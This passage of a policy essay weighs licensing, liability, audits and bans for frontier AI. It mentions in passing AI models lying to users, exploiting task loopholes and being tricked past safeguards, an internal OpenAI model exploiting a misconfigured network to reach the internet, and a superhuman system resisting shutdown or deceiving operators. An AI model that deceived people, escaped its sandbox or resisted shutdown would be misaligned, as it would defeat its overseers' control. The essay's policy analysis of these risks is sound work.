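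The number of judges who must agree also matters, because giving each judge a veto would block too many safe projects. Suppose five judges are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently. They would approve a harmful project 23 per cent of the time if one yes were enough, and refuse a safe project just as often if one no were enough. If the majority decided, either error would happen about 0.1 per cent of the time. Real judges would do worse, since they would all be reading the same safety case, but a single pooled decision is still better than separate vetoes. The approval requirement also has to cover every builder, because, as Bostrom and colleagues warn, if each country follows its own law, the most optimistic country decides for the rest.

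*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that history may not favour its principle. It gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post replying to the paper, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that anyone who wants to stop a project should show the specific harm it would do. This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker against a review limited to projects that could kill large numbers of strangers, because that specific harm is the reason for the review.

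### The calls for licences in 2023

In 2023 several prominent people asked the US Congress for something close to independent approval. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of a licensing system. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the AI industry, called for a regime like the FDA's that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. In September the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which developers would need a licence. The licence would require them to manage risks, test models before deployment, control their data and report incidents, and the licensing body could audit them.

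Congress did not enact the framework, though bills in 2026 again proposed requiring approval before release. The calls for licensing in 2023 did not come only from the industry's opponents. They are not evidence that licensing would work, however, and none gave much detail about what the judges would do.

### How approval of an AI model would run

*Certified Safe* describes a system of independent approval for AI, with one approval required before training and another before deployment. Both would come from an imaginary Federal AI Administration, which would borrow most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

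A company planning a new model would first talk to the regulator informally and report how much computation it meant to use. If the figure was below 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the process would normally end there, though the regulator could make exceptions for models with unusual designs. No existing model had exceeded that threshold when the proposal appeared in August 2024.

For a larger model, a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials would take charge and could refuse approval at each later gate. Before authorising training, the board would look most closely at the company's forecasts of the model's performance at several points during the run, each with a margin of error. The company would have a reason to forecast accurately, because it would have to pay for unnecessary precautions if it forecast too high and could have its training paused if it forecast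 too low. However, current methods predict overall performance better than they predict the sudden appearance of a particular ability.

During training, the company would save copies of the model, test them, and compare the results with its forecasts. If the results fell outside the margin, it would have to revise its forecasts and perhaps tighten security. The board could stop the run, for instance if the model already matched the world's best models after a third of its training and was still improving quickly.

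Aviation shows how exact the requirements for deployment could be. The emergency lights in an airliner must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. *Certified Safe* calls for AI requirements that are just as easy to test, but it does not provide a list and suggests that early versions might have to rely more on general principles. Nobody has a test as clear as timing a light for whether a model would resist human control.

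After training, the company would test the model by trying to draw out its worst behaviour. Where no single test could show whether the model met a requirement, the company would have to argue that it did. The regulator would have full access to the model. It would repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the company which ones, and could add its own. If the model failed, the company could offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask permission for a narrower use. Using the model outside the conditions of its approval would be illegal. After release, the regulator would keep testing and inspecting, and could suspend or revoke the approval.

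The case for copying the FAA rests on its safety record. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people who died abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

### Where drug-style approval fits AI

Carpenter and Ezell examine whether AI meets the conditions a regulator like the FDA needs in order to work. They are more optimistic about finding the developers than about judging the models. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that few companies can do it, and the owners of large data centres could notice an undeclared training run. Cheaper training methods could make developers harder to find, and a developer could move to a country with weaker rules.

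They also give a reason for reviewing AI earlier than drugs. A drug that never reaches the market endangers few people, but somebody could steal an unreleased model and use it. This supports the training authorisation in *Certified Safe*, which has no close equivalent in the sale of medicines.

The comparison with drug approval fits AI less well when regulators must define what they have approved. A drug is a particular molecule, and the experience of thousands of patients with it can be pooled. But developers and customers can alter an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product that needs a new approval.

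Measuring the danger is harder still. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, and how to detect the damage and estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has a comparable list of the harms an advanced AI might cause. Red-teamers tend to look for faults they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

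Even the FDA struggles to make drug companies finish the studies they promise. Companies had promised 85 studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. AI companies are less used to outside scrutiny than drug companies, and many are reluctant to share information about their models.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of AI may not exist yet, but could develop. When American drug law began in 1906, regulators could not block most drugs before sale, and testing methods improved alongside the law over the following decades. Regulators could similarly learn what to measure in AI from lighter rules, such as compulsory reporting. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that waiting is risky because the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from. Congress learned from the 1937 poisoning to demand evidence of drug safety, but far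 more people could die before it learned a comparable lesson about AI.

If nobody can yet measure how dangerous a frontier model is, its developer cannot either, and the developer has more reason than an independent judge to assume the model is safe. The uncertainty is therefore a poor argument for leaving the decision with the developer, although it also makes any approval less reassuring.

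## The case against requiring permission

Most opponents of licensing accept that AI can do serious harm. They would still let builders go ahead on their own judgement and hold them responsible for what happens, because they expect governments to misuse the power to refuse permission. In May 2026 they had to argue this against a White House that had previously opposed regulating AI. Kevin Hassett, the director of its National Economic Council, said the administration might demand proof that an advanced model was safe before its release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House soon played this down, and its June executive order set up only voluntary testing, in a section that Frazier calls "conspicuously hands-off".

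### Learning by building

Developers find many of a model's faults by letting people use it. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues that waiting for permission would discourage this kind of experiment. Companies often develop a new model in months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft.

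A verdict reached before release may also go out of date quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a widely used model faces constantly changing attacks, such as users tricking it into dropping its safeguards and web pages carrying hidden instructions for it. They conclude that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", and that keeping a model safe takes continuous monitoring.

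In comments on the website of Encode, an AI policy group, Helen Toner argues that barriers to release would not reduce many of the most concerning risks, because those risks come from how companies use their models internally. Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the barriers would also lengthen the time when a company has an advanced model that independent experts cannot examine.

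These are good reasons to keep testing a model after release and to distrust a single approval, but they do not show that the builder should decide alone. People learn from mistakes they can survive, and a regulator could allow for these by approving a trial with a few thousand customers and widening it as results came in. Toner's objection applies to a review that covers only release, and a review of training or internal use would let outsiders look sooner. A law could also set a shorter deadline than the FAA's, though hurried judges will make more false approvals.

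Castro adds that foreign developers would keep building models despite American rules, and that anyone could download the ones they published. American companies would bear the cost of the rules while criminals got similar abilities elsewhere. This argument is strong for abilities that foreign models already have, but weaker if American models are well ahead, because a delay in America would then postpone the most dangerous abilities everywhere. It also does not address the harm from accidents that American companies themselves cause.

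On cybersecurity, Castro says the deeper problem is badly written, unfixed software, and he would repair it before restricting the AI. Out of Control's newsletter essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* agrees that it could be reasonable to give defenders early access to powerful models. But then everybody else has to wait, and somebody has to decide how long. If the developer decides, competition will push it to keep the wait short.

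The essay's main complaint is about officials' incentives. The public blames the FDA when an approved drug hurts people, but hardly anyone notices patients who die waiting for a good one. By the essay's account, thousands die this way each year in the case of some heart drugs. Officials therefore lean towards rejecting what they should approve, just as builders lean towards approving what they should reject. That is probably true, and it is a reason to make judges account for delay. The officials' bias matters less where the possible harm is many times larger than the loss from waiting.

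### Punishing disfavoured firms

A government that can hold up a product can demand favours for letting it through. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could extract concessions from AI developers this way, and that demands made at first for the public good could turn into controls on speech. Castro cites Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had recently been in a dispute with the US Department of War. He thinks the dispute would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all of Anthropic's new commercial models.

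*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a real case. After the June order had made testing voluntary, Anthropic expanded access to two models, Fable and Mythos. The White House responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for weeks. The public learned only from the press that another company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that officials had helped to test the model and assured it that the model was safe. The company had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. Londoño complains that outsiders don't know what had made the models too dangerous or what then made them safe enough.

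The episode justifies the fear of abuse, but the government acted without a licensing law. Londoño himself calls the informal system worse than formal licensing. Under a vetting law, officials would have to publish their reasons, hear criticism and appeals, and stay within the powers Congress gave them. He still thinks FDA-style approval is wrong for AI, and wants Congress to pass clear rules that apply only to significant risks.

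However, a licensing law would leave export controls in place, so a hostile administration could use both. A licence is also easier to abuse in one respect. The government has to act to impose export controls, and it may have to justify that action in court, whereas a licensing agency can ruin a product launch by not replying. Congress could prevent this by treating silence as approval after a fixed period, but then an understaffed agency would approve applications it had not read. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, which calls the administration's earlier neglect of AI policy dangerous, still finds "some level of worrying" about censorship and favours warranted. I think this is the most serious of the four arguments, because good drafting can reduce the danger but not remove it.

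### Speech and prior restraint

American courts are far more hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require permission to publish, than to rules that punish people for what they have published. Castro thinks AI models have more in common with publishing than with pharmaceuticals, and notes that the law deals with defamation and fraud after publication. Even the narrow rule that makes former national security officials submit their books for review has caused years of disputes. Out of Control's essay says that drug-style approval of a tool that produces speech "sounds an awful lot like an unconstitutional prior restraint".

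Older cases suggest how a court might rule. In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a licensing rule for exporting encryption software was a prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor carried the burden of proof and a judge could rule promptly. If courts applied that standard to AI, a regulator would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas approval regulation requires the developer to prove that it is safe.

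The reply to the free-speech argument is that a frontier model does more than produce text. When it runs as an agent it can break into a computer, and restricting that ability is like outlawing burglars' tools, which is not censorship. Approval of a training run is also harder to describe as a restraint on speech, because the model does not exist yet. The speech argument is strong if judges reject a model because of the opinions in its output, but weaker if they consider only whether it could attack a power grid. Courts would still have trouble separating speech from dangerous capabilities, since instructions for making a weapon are also text.

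### Protecting incumbents

Big companies can pay lawyers and survive a late launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often cannot. Out of Control's essay points to the drug industry, where mostly large companies go through FDA approval. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects compulsory vetting to harm competition and do little for security. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that even the voluntary federal scheme could turn into gatekeeping that favours established firms.

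A high enough threshold would avoid much of this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would apply only to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. No university laboratory spends close to that much, and a company that does can afford the paperwork. But the rules would start to apply to a challenger just as it was becoming a serious rival, and a delay that a large company could absorb might bankrupt a company with only one product.

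If licences benefit incumbents so much, one might expect the industry to want them, and Sam Altman did ask for one in 2023. More recently, though, a variety of technology trade associations opposed an earlier version of a California bill on AI auditing, according to a California Assembly analysis. Their opposition is weak evidence against the claim that licences benefit incumbents, since trade associations also speak for small firms and the bill was much milder than a licence.

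### Liability in place of permission

Castro would give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests models with the developers' cooperation. Out of Control's essay proposes voluntary testing, common standards and a rapid response to concrete threats. None of this could stop a builder who declined to take part, so the builder's main reason to be careful would be that it might have to pay for the damage.

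In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) works out when the prospect of liability is enough. He compares liability with regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than requiring permission when builders know more than officials about the danger and the cost of precautions, because it lets builders choose the precautions. AI companies know their own models best, although officials may know more about who would misuse them. Liability also usually costs less to administer, because courts get involved only when somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to examine safe projects as well as unsafe ones. The saving would be modest for frontier AI, because a regulator would have few companies to examine.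 Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

The other two factors favour regulation. A builder who could not pay for all the harm, or who expects to escape a lawsuit, has too little reason to be careful. People harmed by an AI system might not know which model was responsible, or might be unable to prove that its developer was at fault rather than the user.

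Shavell concluded that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained. Shavell (1984) finds in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level. Using both is generally better, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. This gives little support to relying on liability alone for catastrophes, but it does not prove the case for licences, because a safety standard backed by inspections is also direct regulation.

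Damages may not deter a firm that cannot pay them in full. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion plans a project with a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. A court can take no more than the firm owns, so the firm can expect to pay at most 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. If a $2 billion precaution would remove the danger, the expected benefit to the public would be 50 times the cost, but a firm that cared only about money would do better to skip it. Doubling the damages would not help, because the firm would already be bankrupt.

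More generally, a firm with assets *A* that does harm *H* can bear at most *A*/*H* of the harm, which here is 1 per cent. In the earlier example of builders' incentives, a company that kept half the gain and bore 1 per cent of the harm would accept up to about a 34 per cent chance of disaster, while the public would accept up to 1 per cent. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell covers it in a later survey of accident law.

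### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have ended in catastrophe. The firm would then pay for the risk it took while it still had money, since it could never cover the damages from an actual catastrophe. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

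Whether this works depends on the size of the risk. Suppose the firm's project also has a 20 per cent chance of a minor accident with the same cause. Liability for the catastrophe leaves $99 billion of the expected harm unpaid. To recover that through the minor accident, a court would have to charge $99 billion divided by 0.2, or $495 billion, nearly five times what the firm owns. If the court took everything the firm owns after either kind of accident, the firm's expected payment would rise from $1 billion to $21 billion, still only about a fifth of the expected harm. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000 instead, the court would have to charge about $5 billion, which the firm could pay.

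Weil's method also requires a near miss to happen first, and a court that can estimate how close it came to disaster. A system that behaved well until it was able to do enormous damage would give no such warning. The method also faces a constitutional obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages will seldom be lawful. The Court has, however, let courts consider harm that might have happened.

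Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. An insurer would study a project before selling a policy and could charge careful firms less. But no insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim, and an insurer has no financial reason to worry about harm above the limit of its policy.

Compulsory insurance also resembles licensing. If a company needs a policy to go ahead and no insurer will sell it one, the insurers have stopped the project. They would in effect be conducting a green-light review, and they would lose more money by approving a dangerous project than by refusing a safe one, which would cost them only the premium.

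### Regulating the company

Some people who dislike both licences and pure liability favour outside checks that cannot stop a project. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to the company rather than to each model. Under most proposals, whether a model is covered depends on how much computation went into training it, which is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. New models of this kind do better when they spend longer on a question, and the threshold does not count that extra computation because it comes after training. A law could instead cover any model found to have dangerous abilities, but that would give developers a reason not to look for them.

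Many dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from a single model. A developer might fail to guard a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together, none of which would need approval by itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. American law therefore regulates many financial firms largely as institutions and drugs as products.

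The comparison is awkward for opponents of requiring permission, because nobody may open a bank in the United States without a charter. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules for AI companies should be, so their argument is compatible with licensing the company. But it counts against reviewing one model at a time and ignoring everything else the developer does.

### Audits in Illinois and California

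American states have started to build checks of this kind while Congress considers its own bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are plans for managing their models' risks. Illinois also requires an independent check, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the main difference from the laws in California and New York. California passed two laws about the checkers in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) give their terms.

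| | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | California: SB 813 | California: AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has duties** | Frontier developers, with the audit only for those with revenue above $500 million | A state agency and the verification bodies it recognises | People who audit AI systems for compliance with state law |
| **Main duty** | Have an independent audit every year | Set the terms for recognising verification bodies | Register with the state |
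| **Date** | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2029 |
| **Must a developer get approval for a model?** | No | No | No |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework and published the required information, and assesses its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the company writes the framework, so a company that promised little in its framework and kept those promises could get a good report for a dangerous model.

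Another clause in the Illinois law more closely resembles a licence, though the Act gives the state no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

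A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case, and the Act gives injured people no new right to sue. Such a fine would hardly deter a firm hoping to save $2 billion by skipping a precaution, though the prospect of a damning report might. The Act partly addresses Toner's worry by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

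Under SB 813, the state will recognise private bodies, called independent verification organisations, as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. If somebody sues over harm done by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore use an audit as evidence of care, but the audit does not give the developer immunity.

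California's AB 1405 will require auditors to register before they can sell the AI compliance audits it covers, but a developer needs nobody's approval to build the system being audited. A registered auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements.

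Some critics of licensing also have concerns about voluntary standards. The Cato Institute warns that these can become compulsory in practice if governments buy only from companies that meet them, or if courts treat them as the measure of reasonable care. To satisfy an auditor, developers might then make their models refuse lawful requests. The institute suggests preventing this by limiting the standards to a short list of catastrophic harms.

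People who want prior approval have the opposite complaint, that the checks come too late. According to Out of Control's essay, AI models often last 10 to 15 months. An auditor who visits once a year may first examine a model after customers have used it for most of that time.

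## The case that no one can give approval yet

Some people think nobody can yet tell a safe superhuman AI from a dangerous one, so a competent judge would have to refuse approval today. They differ from people who want licences, who expect independent judges to be able to tell, and from most opponents of licences, who leave that judgement to the builder. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values, including regulators". They use "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than humans at every mental task.

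They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. They start from how little anyone understands the numbers that training produces. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Developers cannot fix a model by finding and correcting a faulty line, as they could with ordinary software. Developers have also failed at easier problems. Users can still trick today's models into dropping their safeguards, and the models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users.

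A judge can refuse approval without thinking disaster is likely. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and by the earlier formula, a chance that high justifies refusal whenever the harm would be more than nine times the loss from delay. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences thought that if AI came to outperform humans at everything, the chance of an extremely bad outcome would be 10 per cent or more. These estimates are opinions, and nobody has a record to check them against.

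### Lorec's five green lights

Lorec's flight metaphor contains five conditions for an AGI, but Lorec forbids developers to claim approval by arguing that they have met all five.

The first is an obviously correct and nearly complete theory of how flight works and what will happen when the crew start the plane. An AI developer would need to explain beforehand what the trained system would try to do, including in situations unlike its training. Lorec thinks interpretability, the study of a model's internal mechanisms, might be a start, but that knowing which part of a model stores which concept is of little use without predictions about how the model will behave.

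Lorec thinks even less of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Lorec calls this the industry's plan for alignment and says it provides none of the green lights. After a reader objected that researchers had developed the method partly for alignment work, Lorec limited the criticism to how companies use it.

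The second condition is that the pilots rehearse in a simulator until they stop crashing in ways that would have killed them. For AGI, Lorec expects most of this rehearsal to happen on paper, with developers listing everything that could go wrong and finding a way to rule out each item.

The judges would have to assess an AI on paper because it is harder to simulate safely than an aeroplane. A flight simulator calculates the forces on an aircraft without lifting anyone off the ground. But an AI consists of calculations, so a computer that accurately simulated every step would make the same decisions as the original and would already be running an AI. If the original could deceive its operators or break into a network, the copy could too.

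Lorec is right about the computation, but the danger also depends on what the computer is connected to. Developers can run a model on isolated machines, which gives them something like a simulator as long as the isolation holds, but it does not always hold. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model exploited a misconfigured network in September 2026 to get limited internet access. A superhuman system would presumably be better at finding such gaps, and even without one it could influence the people who read its answers.

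Third, just as the crew need a plan to land before the fuel runs out, the developers need a plan for the AGI to stop pursuing its goal before they lose confidence in their theory of alignment. They would have to say in advance when the AGI would stop, and show that their theory could be trusted until then. This would be hard to do for a commercial product that runs indefinitely for millions of customers.

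The fourth condition is a large margin for error, like a runway many times longer than the plane needs. For AI, this means alignment methods that would still work if several of the developers' assumptions were wrong. Nobody has a unit for measuring this margin the way engineers measure a runway in metres.

Last, the crew should "ideally" have parachutes they are fairly confident will work, and have practised using them. The nearest equivalent for AI is a tested way to shut the system down. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's plan for licensing AI in the United States, would require applicants for a training licence to submit shutdown procedures. But successfully shutting down a weaker model would not prove that the same procedure works on a model able to resist it.

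### Three versions of a ban

In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports going ahead. The public could therefore keep the ban in place even if every scientist thought the technology was safe. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* lists the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, and Scher and colleagues say tens of thousands of people signed.

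Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement to implement such a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, which is a green-light review for mid-sized models. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, which took roughly four and five times as much computation. People could keep using existing models.

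The third version is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. Its bill numbers are S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The act would permanently ban superintelligence and place a pause on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, under those rules, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and need the department's final approval before releasing it.

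| | Statement on Superintelligence | MIRI researchers' agreement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could lift it?** | Nobody named | Presumably its Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The department could end the pause, but only Congress could lift the ban |
| **On what evidence?** | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support | Not settled, but perhaps years of success in solving alignment problems, consensus on methods, and controls on misuse | For the pause, working rules and reviews; for the ban, no stated test |
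| **How would anyone check compliance?** | No method given | Tracking chips, inspecting data centres, interviewing researchers | The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage |

Only the agreement includes a detailed system of checks, because its two leading members would not trust each other. Police and intelligence agencies would use supply records, power consumption and inspections to look for existing AI chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to tell whether they were running an existing model or training a new one.

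The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think the limits would fail without it, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with 10²² operations in a little over four years, and would no longer need approval. A single invention could speed this up, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress.

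Research is harder to monitor than chips. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and they propose that governments interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. They admit that a government could abuse these powers to control its own citizens, but argue that without a halt, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. That may be true if somebody is about to build one and can control it, but governments would have the powers to track researchers either way.

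Under the American bill, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would bind only the United States, though it would also direct the government to seek international agreements. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

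*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as holding companies to promises they had already made. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and the release accuses them of taking no "meaningful steps" to keep those promises. The accusation leaves out a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training, which Help Net Security had reported in August, although that pause was voluntary.

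The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, but reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, while both versions of the bill remained in committee.

### Could the ban ever end?

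One objection is that no first attempt could meet these standards, so a temporary ban would become permanent. The Wright brothers would have failed Lorec's test, as Lorec more or less admits. Lorec replies that they endangered only themselves, which explains why they did not need to pass the test but not how anyone could pass it.

The objection is correct about the bill, as its sponsors intend. They want the ban on superintelligence to be permanent, although any later Congress could repeal it. ControlAI's plan has a similar split. Its regulator could license large training runs and would require a safety case for systems with worrying abilities, but the plan forbids any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

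Scher and colleagues want their halt to end. They accept that a pause of perhaps five years might greatly reduce the risk, but they would prepare for one lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. If it proves easier than they fear, governments can lift the restrictions early. Their conditions are demanding but possible to meet, since researchers could build a record by solving alignment problems in existing models.

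The Statement is more open to the objection because it does not specify who decides when a consensus is broad enough. A few prominent dissenters could prolong the ban for years, or a government could declare a consensus that most scientists denied. The agreement's Executive Council would avoid that confusion, but its members could have reasons for lifting the ban that were unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders wondering whether to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves, for fear that a secret project would build it first.

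### What exactly would be illegal?

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they published on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human abilities across "most domains". Neither summary specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how to count domains, which a court would want to know before sentencing someone to 20 years in prison.

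Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, and nobody can safely test for that capability. Roll Call reports a further ban on systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues say current models already lie to their users, so the ban, read literally, might outlaw products now on sale.

Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, raises a similar problem with proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve training software would count, or letting the agent run experiments and choose the best results. Without a clear answer, he is not sure what a ban would prohibit.

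Scher and colleagues largely avoid the definition problem by limiting computation, which inspectors can measure without deciding how intelligent a model is. The bill does the same for its temporary pause. But computation is a rough guide to danger; o1-mini, for example, was small but capable. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, so they set the limit low and accept that it will stop some harmless models. They also see early signs that future gains may depend less on large training runs. The definition problem is therefore a strong objection to a criminal ban on "superintelligence", but a weaker one to a limit on computation, which is enforceable even though it will sometimes misclassify models.

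### Learning about safety without building

Some developers would reply that they can learn how to make superhuman AI safe only by building it, just as the Wrights discovered their machine's fault in turning by flying it. The agreement allows some learning of this kind. Researchers could keep studying existing models and, with approval, train medium-sized ones using established methods, but they could not build larger models to see what new problems appeared.

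Scher and colleagues think it would be too late to act once those problems appeared, because no reliable method predicts when a model will become dangerous. Once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control everyone who might run a copy as well as everyone who might train another.

A related proposal is to pause only briefly and have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues say this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but call it "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems might not be clever enough to solve alignment, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. Developers would also need to trust the AI's work, or at least be able to control the AI and check its output, before alignment was solved.

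They themselves expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in advanced systems, which weakens their reply. If they are right, years of success with today's models would not show that a method works on a superintelligence, and the halt would keep anyone from finding out. Better theory might supply some of the missing evidence. They also suggest that governments might lift the halt only once there was a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Somebody would still have to decide whether to let that project train the first model more dangerous than any before it.

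## Can judges tell a safe first attempt from an unsafe one?

Physicists have faced this question with an atomic bomb and two particle colliders, when they had to decide whether something nobody had tried before might destroy the Earth. The Army board that backed Langley learned of its mistake when his machine fell into a river, but these judges could not count on surviving a failed trial. As far as anyone can tell, all their verdicts were right. That record is weaker evidence of their skill than it might seem, because a panel that approved everything would have the same record, and nobody would be alive to report a disastrously wrong verdict.

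### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, had considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. If the explosion were hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, which make up most of the air, the energy released might heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, spreading the reaction around the world. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, several scientists calculated that this could not happen.

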